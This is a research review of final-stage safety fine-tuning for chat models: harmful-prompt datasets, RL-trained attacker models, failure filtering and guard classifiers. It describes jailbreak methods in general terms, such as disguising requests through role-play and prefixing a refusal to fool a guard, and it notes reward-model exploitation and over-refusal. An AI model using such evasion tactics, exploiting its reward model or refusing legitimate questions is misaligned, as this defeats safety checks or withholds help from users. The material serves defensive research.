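# Red-Teaming Prompts as a Final Safety Fine-Tuning Stage for Aligned Chat Models

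## Why would an aligned chat model need another round of safety training?

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation and carry out requests. Developers call it "aligned" when, after it has learned to predict text, they have trained it further toward the answers people prefer. A final safety stage is one more short round of this further training, or fine-tuning, after ordinary alignment. It uses harmful requests, usually ones that the model has already answered when it should have declined. In the automated version, one program labels the model's answers as safe or unsafe and another ranks them, so nobody has to annotate them by hand.

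Whether an aligned chat model needs another round of safety training depends on what its developers aligned it to, which depends on how they built it.

### How developers make a chat model

The first step is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from an enormous body of text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining Meta's open model of that name on 2 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue a passage but converses poorly. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) rules out raw pretrained models as a comparison group because they cannot follow instructions and often fail to produce coherent dialogue.

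The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The dataset can be small. Touvron and colleagues stopped at 27,540 examples after finding that a few clean ones improved the model more than millions from third parties.

The last step is preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another model picks the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the chat model to produce answers that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs. Both methods keep the chat model close to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the chat model from the start of the round.

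Training restrains a chat model because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a chat model pushed hard enough to score well will exploit the reward model's mistakes. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic showed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained chat models against one reward model and checked them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other.

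### Aligned to what?

Nothing in this recipe mentions harm. The model learns whatever the preferences reward, and the people who collect them can leave safety out.

Zephyr-7B is a clear case, because its developers said they were concerned with helpfulness and had not considered whether the model produced harmful outputs. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the pretrained model Mistral-7B on about 200,000 dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. For the preference step, they used 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 had rated on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. They took the top-rated answer as the preferred one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. The model did very well by their standard, beating a Llama 2 chat model ten times its size on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 grades.

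Researchers use red teaming to find out whether a model produces harmful outputs. The term comes from computer security, where it means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) uses it for both probing a language model for harmful outputs and updating the model to avoid them. A red-teaming prompt is a request that a person or program writes to make a model produce harmful content. Touvron and colleagues give a mild example, which asks for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars. An early version of their chat model wrote the email, a plea from a traveller who claims to have been robbed. A later version, after safety training, refused and called the request unethical.

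In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) gave the released Zephyr-7B-beta model harmful prompts from three public collections. A classifier judged only 62.94% of its answers harmless.

Someone who looks only at helpfulness would call the scam email a good answer, since it does what the user asked. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly for helpfulness or mainly for harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a helpfulness-trained model that scores well below that on harmlessness is systematically picking the more harmful answer. Training for helpfulness alone can therefore make a model less safe. In the same experiments, chat models trained purely for helpfulness were far easier to red-team than those trained for both.

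### Three measures

Zephyr's 62.94% is a harmless response rate: the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a judge, human or automatic, considers harmless. Higher is safer. Many studies report the attack success rate instead, the percentage of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, where lower is safer. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of red teaming, give the usual formula as a fraction:

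$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\sum_i I(Q_i)}{|D|}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test prompts, and $I(Q_i)$ equals 1 if the model complies with the harmful prompt $Q_i$ and 0 if it does not. The value of $I$ depends on how compliance is judged. Some researchers just search the answer for stock phrases such as "I am sorry", while others have a language model judge it.

With one answer per prompt and the same judge, the two rates add up to 100%, so Zephyr's figure corresponds to an attack success rate of about 37%. Converting between studies is riskier because the prompts and judges differ.

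Neither number is useful alone, since a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. A third measure is therefore needed for over-refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Lin and colleagues call this "overkill" and give the examples of a user who wants to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program) or find a place to "shoot" a good photo. Touvron and colleagues call it false refusal. With all their safety data in the training mix, it affected only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it was much more common on 210 borderline prompts that they had chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

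### Where the model starts from

Studies of safety fine-tuning begin from quite different models, and it is easy to read their results as if they did not.

Some models are trained only to be helpful. Zephyr is one because its training left out safety, while others are helpful-only by design. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o whose developers filtered safety-related queries and refusals out of its training data, then trained it against a reward model to answer every query. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) also starts with purely helpful assistants and then trains them to be harmless. According to *Who Pays More for Safety?*, developers withhold such models from the public, and there is no guarantee that the models are free of safety training.

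Most of the open chat models that people download have already had safety training, but they still need work, mainly on their response to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, to get round that training. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any extra training, gave harmful answers to 1.1% of the prompts in a set of plainly harmful requests and 11.5% in a set of jailbreaks. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) applied one more round of DPO to four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families that had already been through preference training.

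Other models have had their safety training deliberately removed. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used "abliterated" variants of Llama, Qwen and Yi models, which no longer have their built-in guardrails. To study what safety training does, a researcher needs a model that can converse but lacks that training. If no helpful-only version is available, the next best option is to strip the safety training from a released model. Kumar and colleagues say that their models must then learn safe behaviour entirely from the new training. That may be slightly overstated, because a model that has stopped refusing could still retain traces of its earlier safety training, and might relearn safe behaviour faster than a model that never had it.

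A model's safety before the extra training limits how much it can improve. On those jailbreaks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct can improve by at most 11.5 percentage points, while Zephyr could improve by about 37 on its own test. A large drop in harmful answers may therefore depend as much on which model the researchers picked as on their method.

### From crowdworkers to classifiers

Before it was automated, safety training needed a lot of people. At Anthropic in 2022, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke their models and choose the more harmful of two replies at each turn. This produced about 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, which they mixed with helpfulness data to train their reward models. Ganguli and colleagues report that the workforce was 324 people in the United States, who produced 38,961 attacks. Most worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk for $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations.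 At that rate, wages for all the attacks would have been about $58,000 to $74,000, excluding researchers' time. Meta's effort for Llama 2 the next year was much larger. Touvron and colleagues collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for helpfulness and safety together, and trained a separate reward model for each because a single one can struggle to judge both. Over 350 people took part in the red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Repeated rounds helped, and on the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45. But people had to attack the new version of the model in each round.

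Human labeling was the first part of safety training to be automated. *Constitutional AI* used a model instead of crowdworkers to judge harmlessness. By 2024, Zhang and colleagues could run the whole extra stage on Zephyr without new human annotation, using one public model to label the answers and another to rank them. More recent work also automates the attacks. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), which studies small models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, a program generates new red-teaming prompts from the model's current failures, and classifiers evaluate the answers. *ThinkSafe* (2026) similarly trains reasoning models on their own answers, keeping only those that a safety classifier accepts. People still do some of the work, but earlier in the process. Zhang and colleagues took their prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that another team had built using its own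 red teaming.

### The steps in order

In the form that Zhang and colleagues used, the final safety stage runs as follows.

1. The developers collect harmful prompts, in this case 9,000 of them.
2. The model that they want to make safer answers each prompt, here twice.
3. A safety classifier labels every answer safe or unsafe, and the developers keep only the prompts that drew a harmful answer, which left about 1,500.
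4. A reward model ranks the two answers to each remaining prompt by helpfulness, regardless of safety.
5. The developers fine-tune the model on the labels and rankings, with a copy of the starting model as the reference.
6. They test the result on other harmful prompts, and also check that the model is still helpful.

For step 5, Zhang and colleagues devised a loss function, Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO), that uses both the safety labels and the helpfulness rankings. Other teams change or omit parts of the procedure. Gupta and colleagues skip the ranking and train the model to imitate its own safe answers to prompts it sometimes fails on. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues keep the model's unsafe answers as the rejected half of each pair, but take the safe answers from two unrelated models.

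## Where do the harmful prompts come from, and which are worth training on?

Developers can get harmful prompts from people, public collections, or other models. These sources overlap because models now write most of the prompts in the large public collections. Many prompts from any of these sources will be useless for training a particular model, usually because it already refuses them.

### Prompts written by people

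Anthropic and Meta paid people to attack their models, but ordinary users also attack chat models without pay, and some of their conversations are public. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, used two public collections of these conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The team took conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and gave the users' prompts to Tulu2-7B, a chat model with light safety training. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer. GPT-4 then identified the tricks in each prompt, mostly changes of style, format, genre or context, and the team grouped these into about 5,700 distinct tactics.

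The users' prompts averaged 6.3 tactics each, compared with 1.8 in a sample from Anthropic's crowdworker data. This slightly overstates the difference, because the team had already removed every user prompt that Tulu2-7B could handle. Still, real users evidently try some tactics that paid attackers do not.

### Public collections

The prompts for the Zephyr experiment came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. To build it, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) sorted harm into 19 categories and wrote guidelines and example prompts for each. They then had language models write similar prompts in mild, moderate and severe versions. A Llama 3 70B that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions wrote 63.6% of the prompts, and an "uncensored" model wrote another 14%. Smaller Llama models supplied the answers. A team of more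 than 28 annotators, working with an AI system, labelled each question-and-answer pair for safety and severity.

BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same line of work, took all its prompts from the internet. Ji and colleagues think this limited the prompts' quality and left some kinds of harm thinly covered. They also found that their newer dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, spans a wider range of meanings and prompt lengths than BeaverTails, though both datasets are their own.

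WildJailbreak, which the WildTeaming team built from their mined tactics, has 262,000 prompt-and-answer pairs in four parts:

| Part | Pairs | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 50,050 | GPT-4, across 13 risk categories |
| Direct harmless requests that sound harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 |
| Disguised harmful requests | 82,728 | GPT-4 and Mixtral, adding two to seven tactics to a direct harmful request |
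| Disguised harmless requests | 78,706 | The same method, starting from harmless requests |

The harmless parts are meant to discourage over-refusal. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and each disguised harmful prompt is paired with the refusal to the direct version of the same request.

### Training a model to attack

A developer can also train one model to attack another. The attacker writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a safety classifier scores the answer for harmfulness. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts that draw harmful answers, with a penalty for drifting away from natural language.

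An attacker model rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second weakness after the first. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning raises the success rate but makes the prompts very similar. In one experiment, an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, repeatedly wrote "How to gain access to a secure network" with almost no change in wording.

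One proposed remedy is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce things in proportion to their reward instead of hunting for the single best one. Suppose that only two prompts exist, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.7. An attacker that maximises reward always writes the first, while a GFlowNet writes the first 53% of the time and the second 47%. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models*, define the reward of a prompt $x$ as

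$$R(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(\text{harmful} \mid x, y)\big]\right)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

The first factor is high when the target's answers $y$ look harmful to the classifier. The second is high when an ordinary language model finds the prompt natural, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each factor counts. Training minimises

$$\left(\log Z + \log p_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\right)^2$$

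where $p_\theta(x)$ is the attacker's probability of writing $x$ and $Z$ is a learned constant. The loss reaches zero when $p_\theta(x) = R(x)/Z$, which is the proportional rule.

In practice, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were hard to balance, particularly against targets with safety training, so Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They kept every high-scoring prompt from the first stage and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them all equally. Against Google's small chat model Gemma-2b-it, this raised the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer from about 12% to 85%. Generating prompts this way takes much more work than downloading a dataset. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the target, the first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second about two.

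### Failure filtering

In failure filtering, the developer keeps only the prompts that draw at least one harmful answer from the model being trained. This step cut Zhang and colleagues' 9,000 prompts to about 1,500.

The safety classifier's labels also give each prompt a harmful rate, the share of its sampled answers that are harmful. For $K$ answers to a prompt $p$,

$$\mathrm{hr}(p) = \frac{\text{number of harmful answers}}{K}$$

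In an invented example, a model responds 64 times to each of three prompts. It refuses the first prompt every time, so that prompt's harmful rate is 0. It gives 12 harmful answers to the second, a rate of 12/64 or about 19%, and 64 to the third, a rate of 100%.

Training on the first prompt would teach the model little, because the model already answers it safely. The second is the most useful, with 12 mistakes to correct and 52 safe answers the model could imitate. The third exposes the worst failure, but the model has produced no safe answer to imitate. Failure filtering alone would keep the third prompt, but Gupta and colleagues have to drop it because they train on the model's own safe answers. They call the remaining prompts the eligible pool.

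Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak 64 times. It never failed on 2,607 of the prompts, always failed on 5, and sometimes failed on the other 2,388. Only those 2,388 were eligible for training, so more than half of the prompts were of no use for training this model, even though the collection was built to break models. Most of the eligible prompts were also fairly easy for the model. About 31% drew harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and under 5% drew them at least 80% of the time.

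Which prompts are selected depends on how many answers are sampled per prompt. If a prompt draws a harmful answer with probability $h$ and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ samples is $1-(1-h)^K$. When $h$ is 5%, that chance is about 10% with two samples and 96% with 64. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the similar point that repeated sampling from one fixed prompt can uncover rare failures without a cleverer attack.

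Zhang and colleagues sampled only two answers per prompt. Their filter would have a 75% chance of catching a prompt on which Zephyr fails half the time, and would usually miss one on which it rarely fails. The 1,500 prompts they kept were therefore probably harder than the average prompt on which Zephyr could fail, even though the researchers never sorted them by difficulty.

Sampling more answers per prompt takes more compute and creates more chances for classifier error. Gupta and colleagues' procedure needed 320,000 answers for 5,000 prompts, while Zhang and colleagues' needed 18,000 for 9,000. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, a prompt that the model always refuses has a 2% chance of passing a two-answer filter and a 47% chance of passing a 64-answer one. Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by counting an answer as harmful only when at least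 two of three classifiers flagged it.

A developer has to repeat the filtering for each model, because models fail on different prompts. When Lee and colleagues trained a REINFORCE attacker against Gemma-2b-it, 98% of its prompts succeeded on that model, but none succeeded on nine of the ten other models they tried. Prompts from their two-stage GFlowNet attacker transferred better, but their success rate fell from 85% on Gemma-2b-it to 27% on Llama-2-7b-chat.

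### The model's own answers, or borrowed ones

Fine-tuning on an answer raises the probability of everything in it, including its length, tone and phrasing. If the model wrote the answer itself, most of that was already likely, and the main effect is that the model gives the safe response more often. Public collections come with answers, so a developer could train on those instead of sampling answers from the model, but an answer written by another model also teaches that model's habits.

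Preference training makes the model less likely to give the rejected, unsafe answer in each pair, which does little good if the model would never have given that answer. The answers in PKU-SafeRLHF came from Llama models with basic instruction training, and a different model's unsafe answers may be worded quite differently.

Borrowed answers can also be bad. The WildTeaming team fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model on general instructions from which they had removed refusals, and it gave harmful answers to 59% of the direct requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. Adding existing public safety data, including the preferred answers from two preference datasets, raised the rate to 66%. The team suspect that the preferred answer in a pair may still be a poor one. Adding WildJailbreak instead lowered the rate to 3%. GPT-3.5 had written the WildJailbreak refusals, so borrowed answers evidently work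 well enough when they are good.

That weakens the case for sampling from the model itself, at least when the only aim is to stop harmful answers. The argument about side effects still seems sound, but none of these experiments tested it by training one model on the same prompts with both kinds of answer.

As a halfway option, Lee and colleagues told the target model to refuse each attack, recorded its response, and trained it to give that refusal without the instruction. This yields safe answers in the model's own words, even for prompts on which it otherwise always fails. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that, for the prompts they had to drop, a stronger model could write a safe answer and the target could rewrite it in its own style.

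### Does variety help?

Lee and colleagues compared six prompt-generation methods by fine-tuning six copies of Gemma-2b-it. They trained each copy to refuse 1,024 prompts from one method, then tested it on prompts from all six. The copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet prompts was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods. None of the other five copies withstood the GFlowNet attacks.

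Lee and colleagues credit diversity, but the other prompt sets were weak comparisons. The REINFORCE prompts were nearly identical. Another attacker, trained with the PPO algorithm and a novelty bonus, found no successful prompts against Gemma-2b-it, so the copy fine-tuned on its output was trained only on prompts the model already refused. Only the two-stage GFlowNet prompts were both varied and effective, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two qualities.

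*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, is more informative. It repeated the test on four newer models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and added a new method. This method periodically trains the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then starts a new attacker, which has to find different ones. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that the four models withstood.

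| Prompts used for training | Prompts imitating known examples | REINFORCE | PPO with novelty bonus | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 8 | 18 | 3 | 11 |
| Prompts imitating known examples | 99 | 28 | 51 | 19 | 17 |
| REINFORCE | 99 | 100 | 83 | 63 | 45 |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 99 | 87 | 100 | 61 | 51 |
| GFlowNet | 100 | 93 | 84 | 98 | 72 |
| Active Attacks | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

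The second row is good evidence for failure filtering. An attacker model wrote those prompts after seeing a few examples from public datasets, and the four models already withstood 98% of them. Training on them left the models vulnerable to more than 80% of the GFlowNet attacks. Training on the REINFORCE prompts worked much better even though they were repetitive, presumably because the models had failed on them. Among the effective sets, the more varied ones protected against a wider range of attacks.

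The table also shows that GFlowNet prompts were less varied than they had seemed. Lee and colleagues measured the prompts' diversity by the distance between numerical representations of their meanings. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could score well on this measure even if they all belonged to one category of harm. Many of the GFlowNet prompts against one model were different ways to ask where somebody lives. Active Attacks found prompts in 6 of the classifier's 11 categories.

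Some of the attacks it finds are dubious, however. One that counted as successful was "What is the treatment of choice for tetanus patients?", which the classifier labelled as specialised advice. Learning to refuse that question makes a model less useful and no safer, but raises its score in the table. Yun and colleagues checked that their training did not hurt general knowledge and reasoning, but those tests would not reveal over-refusal.

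*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measures topic diversity directly. It represents each successful attack by the internal features of a safety classifier and scores it by its distance from its nearest neighbours. The method rewards the attacker for covering new topics, and starts from a snippet of ordinary text so that each attack has a different setting. Against GPT-4o, an earlier method called CALM succeeded 83% of the time but repeatedly produced stories about assassins. RedTopic succeeded 24% of the time, but its topic-diversity score was thirteen times CALM's.

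There is little evidence on whether such prompts make better training data. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a mixture of one-third RedTopic attacks paired with refusals and two-thirds ordinary instructions. On two outside sets of harmful prompts, it refused 25% more on average than after training on prompts from DiveR-CT, another earlier method. They did not compare RedTopic with a GFlowNet, and a result on GPT-2 may not hold for a modern chat model.

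### Variety, difficulty or quantity?

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, found that six older collections of prompts concentrated on a few subjects, such as violent crime and sexual content. To cover subjects more evenly, they had a model invent characters with different motives and write requests in each one's voice, and then disguised many of the requests. They compared the new dataset with the older ones by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on each. Training on their 18,773 examples gave an average attack success rate 20% lower than training on WildJailbreak, the best of the older collections.

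The gains were uneven. On AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, the attack success rate was 44% before training, 46% after training on Anthropic's crowdworker data, 14% after WildJailbreak and 9% after TRIDENT. On HarmBench, one of the older collections did slightly better than TRIDENT. The datasets also differed in their answers, and GPT-4o-mini wrote TRIDENT's answers to a careful template, so the variety of its prompts may not explain all of the improvement. But Wu and colleagues also varied the wording, intent and disguises separately, and report that each contributed substantially.

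*WildTeaming at Scale* gives the clearest evidence that adding more prompts of one kind cannot make up for leaving out another. Without safety data, the team's model gave harmful answers to 71% of the disguised requests in their test. Training on only the direct part of WildJailbreak almost eliminated harmful answers to HarmBench's direct requests, but the model still gave them to 57.5% of the disguised requests. Training on only the disguised part cut failures on disguised requests to 2.5%, but the model still failed on 21% of the direct ones. With both parts, it failed on 3% or fewer of either kind.

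Difficulty also matters, because a prompt that the model always handles safely is almost useless for training. Gupta and colleagues found that, among prompts the model sometimes fails on, favouring the hardest made the model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. No experiment here varies all three factors independently, but together the experiments suggest that a developer should first make sure that the model fails on the prompts, then cover more kinds of request, and only then add more prompts of each kind.

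WildTeaming reports a large improvement from 2,000 safety examples. It took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary instructions, for the model to respond properly to more than 95% of harmful and harmless test prompts combined. But the training started from a base model, which had to learn to converse and to refuse at the same time. An aligned chat model has less to learn and may need far fewer examples.

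## How does a classifier decide which answers are harmful?

A person who spent a minute on each answer would need 300 hours to label the 18,000 answers in the Zephyr experiment. A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guard, could label them in about nine minutes, based on the 29 milliseconds per exchange that Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured for one widely used guard in *REALGUARD*.

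### What goes in and what comes out

Most guards are language models fine-tuned on exchanges already marked safe or unsafe. A guard reads a prompt, an answer and a policy that defines what counts as harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives its guard a one-paragraph policy and a list of 27 categories of harm. Under that policy, refusals, warnings and academic discussion are safe, but practical help with something harmful is unsafe even if the answer opens with a refusal. The guard needs the prompt because the same words can be innocent or dangerous depending on what was asked. For example, "Leave it under the seat and walk away" could be about a lost umbrella or a bomb.

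Some guards write the label as a word. Others calculate a probability $p$ that the answer is harmful, and learn by minimising the error

$$L = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. If the guard gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives the same answer 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and training corrects the guard much more strongly.

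The developer then has to choose a threshold above which an answer counts as unsafe. A low threshold catches more harm but flags more harmless answers. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a 2025 guard from the Chinese company Alibaba, similarly lets the user count borderline answers as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). Liu and colleagues found that its largest version caught 83% of harmful answers on the strict setting and 74% on the loose one. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 83.9% to 83.3%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to which mistakes a guard makes.

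### Three common guards

The Zephyr experiment used the HarmBench classifier as a cheaper alternative to GPT-4. The classifier is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned to judge harmful content. Given a harmful request and an answer, it outputs "yes" if the answer carries out the request and "no" if it doesn't. The researchers also used the classifier to score the trained model, so its mistakes could affect both the training and the measured gain.

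Llama Guard 3 is an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) describes it as outputting "safe" or "unsafe" based on a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. It judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful, all at the same time.

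It makes sense to judge refusal and harm separately, because an answer can be harmless without refusing, or can open with a refusal and then give harmful help anyway. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) warns that guards may misjudge answers that mix a refusal with unsafe help. Lenin and colleagues found that putting a single sentence of refusal before a harmful answer could make an earlier version of their guard misjudge it.

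### How accurate are they?

The two most important measures of a guard are recall, the share of harmful answers that it flags, and precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

The F1 scores in the table are Lenin and colleagues' averages over six sets of labelled answers. The accuracy and recall figures come from Liu and colleagues, who used five of those sets. A dash means they did not report a figure for that guard.

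| Guard | Year | Parameters | Average F1 | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 8 billion | 70.5 | 76.0 | 53.6 |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 7 billion | 81.4 | 82.6 | 72.3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 2025 | 20 billion | 80.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 2025 | 8 billion | 83.6 | 83.9 | 83.0 |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | 3 billion | 82.5 | – | – |
| REALGUARD | 2026 | 8 billion | – | 84.1 | 83.0 |
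| HaloGuard 2.0 | 2026 | 0.8 billion | 83.6 | – | – |

Llama Guard 3 misses almost half of the harmful answers. The best newer guards miss about one in six, but they are only slightly more accurate overall than WildGuard was in 2024. In a third comparison, *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a similarly small gap, with an average F1 of 84.1 for Qwen3Guard and 82.4 for WildGuard.

HaloGuard 2.0 is very small, but its tie for first place is weak evidence that it is as good as Qwen3Guard. Its developers built part of its training data from its mistakes on the same six test sets, though they kept the test items themselves out. They also took rival models' scores from earlier reports, which may have used different samples. For the SafeRLHF set, they used 5,978 answers, while Liu and colleagues used 2,000.

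Scores may have levelled off partly because the test labels are unreliable, and a guard should not be expected to match wrong labels. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the test sets and 18.1% to differences of policy. These shares could be too high, because the team was assessing its own guard.

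Scores also vary widely between test sets. WildGuard's F1 is 94.7 on answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, but 64.2 on SafeRLHF. A classifier has an advantage on the dataset it was trained on. Ji and colleagues trained one on PKU-SafeRLHF that matched 93% of that dataset's labels, while Llama Guard 2 matched 88%.

### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

A guard can do fairly well on these tests while making little use of the answer. Lenin and colleagues found this when they gave the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 332 pairs of answers, each with one safe and one harmful answer to the same prompt. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer. A guard that judged the answers badly would sometimes make that mistake, so its absence suggests that this guard was relying on the prompt.

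The cause seems to have been the training data, in which 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token. The guard could usually predict the label from the start of the answer. Lenin and colleagues generated 106,043 more answers, pairing every safe one with a harmful answer to the same prompt in similar words. They trained a copy of the guard on these and averaged its weights with the original's. The average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

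This fault would be especially damaging in a final safety stage, where every prompt is harmful. The labels are meant to separate good answers to these prompts from bad ones, but a guard that judges by the prompt would flag good refusals too. Lenin and colleagues report the paired test only for their own guard, so it is unclear how many other guards have the problem.

### Do guards agree with people?

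Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge their models, and checked it against human labels. They took 100 answers from each of ten chat models, all in response to prompts from Egida, their own collection of harmful requests. Five of the researchers labelled the answers "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain", with three labels per answer. With the "uncertain" labels left out, Llama Guard 3 agreed with the annotators 77.67% of the time on average, ranging from 74.22% to 81.00% depending on the annotator. The researchers report that the annotators agreed with one another less often, 75.48% of the time, and conclude that Llama Guard 3 is reliable.

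That comparison is probably unfair to the human annotators. The 75.48% appears to be the rate at which all three agreed, and three people will agree less often than two. The published counts allow a fairer comparison between pairs of annotators. Each answer has three pairs, which makes 3,000 in all. Excluding pairs in which either annotator chose "uncertain" leaves 2,736, and the two annotators agree in 2,407 of these, or 88%. That is about ten points higher than Llama Guard 3's 77.67%, which is itself less impressive than it sounds because calling every answer safe would have matched 63.5% of the definite labels.

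Leaving out "uncertain" labels raises both agreement rates. The annotators chose "uncertain" 141 times in 3,000, often because they saw no harm in the question, as with "Why should guns be banned entirely?" Llama Guard 3 has no such option, so counting those labels would add 141 disagreements and lower its agreement rate to about 74%. Agreement between two people would fall to 81%, which is still higher than Llama Guard 3's rate but by a smaller margin.

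Llama Guard 3's classifications matched human judgements well on weapons, cybercrime, self-harm and hate, but less well on fake news and misinformation. Misinformation is presumably harder for a small model to recognise because this often requires knowing that a claim is false, whereas instructions for making a weapon can be recognised from the text alone.

A guard that agrees with people on one set of answers may disagree with them on another. According to *Who Judges the Judges?*, the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges against 6,642 human-verified labels. The judges' performance dropped substantially when several conditions changed together, such as the attack, the model under attack and the type of request. To learn how well a guard will label a particular model's answers, a developer should therefore check a sample of those answers by hand.

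### "Safer" does not mean "safe"

A safety label describes a single answer, but many public datasets only compare two answers. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. One answer explains how to pick the lock, and the other suggests trying the back windows. The second is safer, but it still helps with a burglary. A developer who treats it as the safe answer in preference training will teach the model to suggest the windows.

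Kumar and colleagues found this problem on a large scale while building PiKacHHU, the dataset for their curriculum training. They had GPT-4o-mini label both answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and it judged 82.2% of the "chosen" answers unsafe. In 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker data, it judged 87.2% of the "rejected" answers safe. A "rejected" answer in HH-RLHF is often just the less helpful one. In one pair, a user asks for a US senator's home address, and the rejected answer is a polite refusal. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the original 92,840.

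These figures do not show that the original annotators made mistakes. Every answer in PKU-SafeRLHF also has its own safety label, so users can select safe answers directly. Many requests in HH-RLHF are ordinary, and both answers to them would normally be safe.

The audit also used a model as the judge, and its figures for PKU-SafeRLHF are surprisingly high. GPT-4o-mini rated almost 98% of the rejected answers unsafe, and about 90% of all answers in the audited pairs. By Ji and colleagues' labels, roughly half of the answers in the full dataset are unsafe. Either the audited pairs were worse than average or GPT-4o-mini was much stricter than the annotators.

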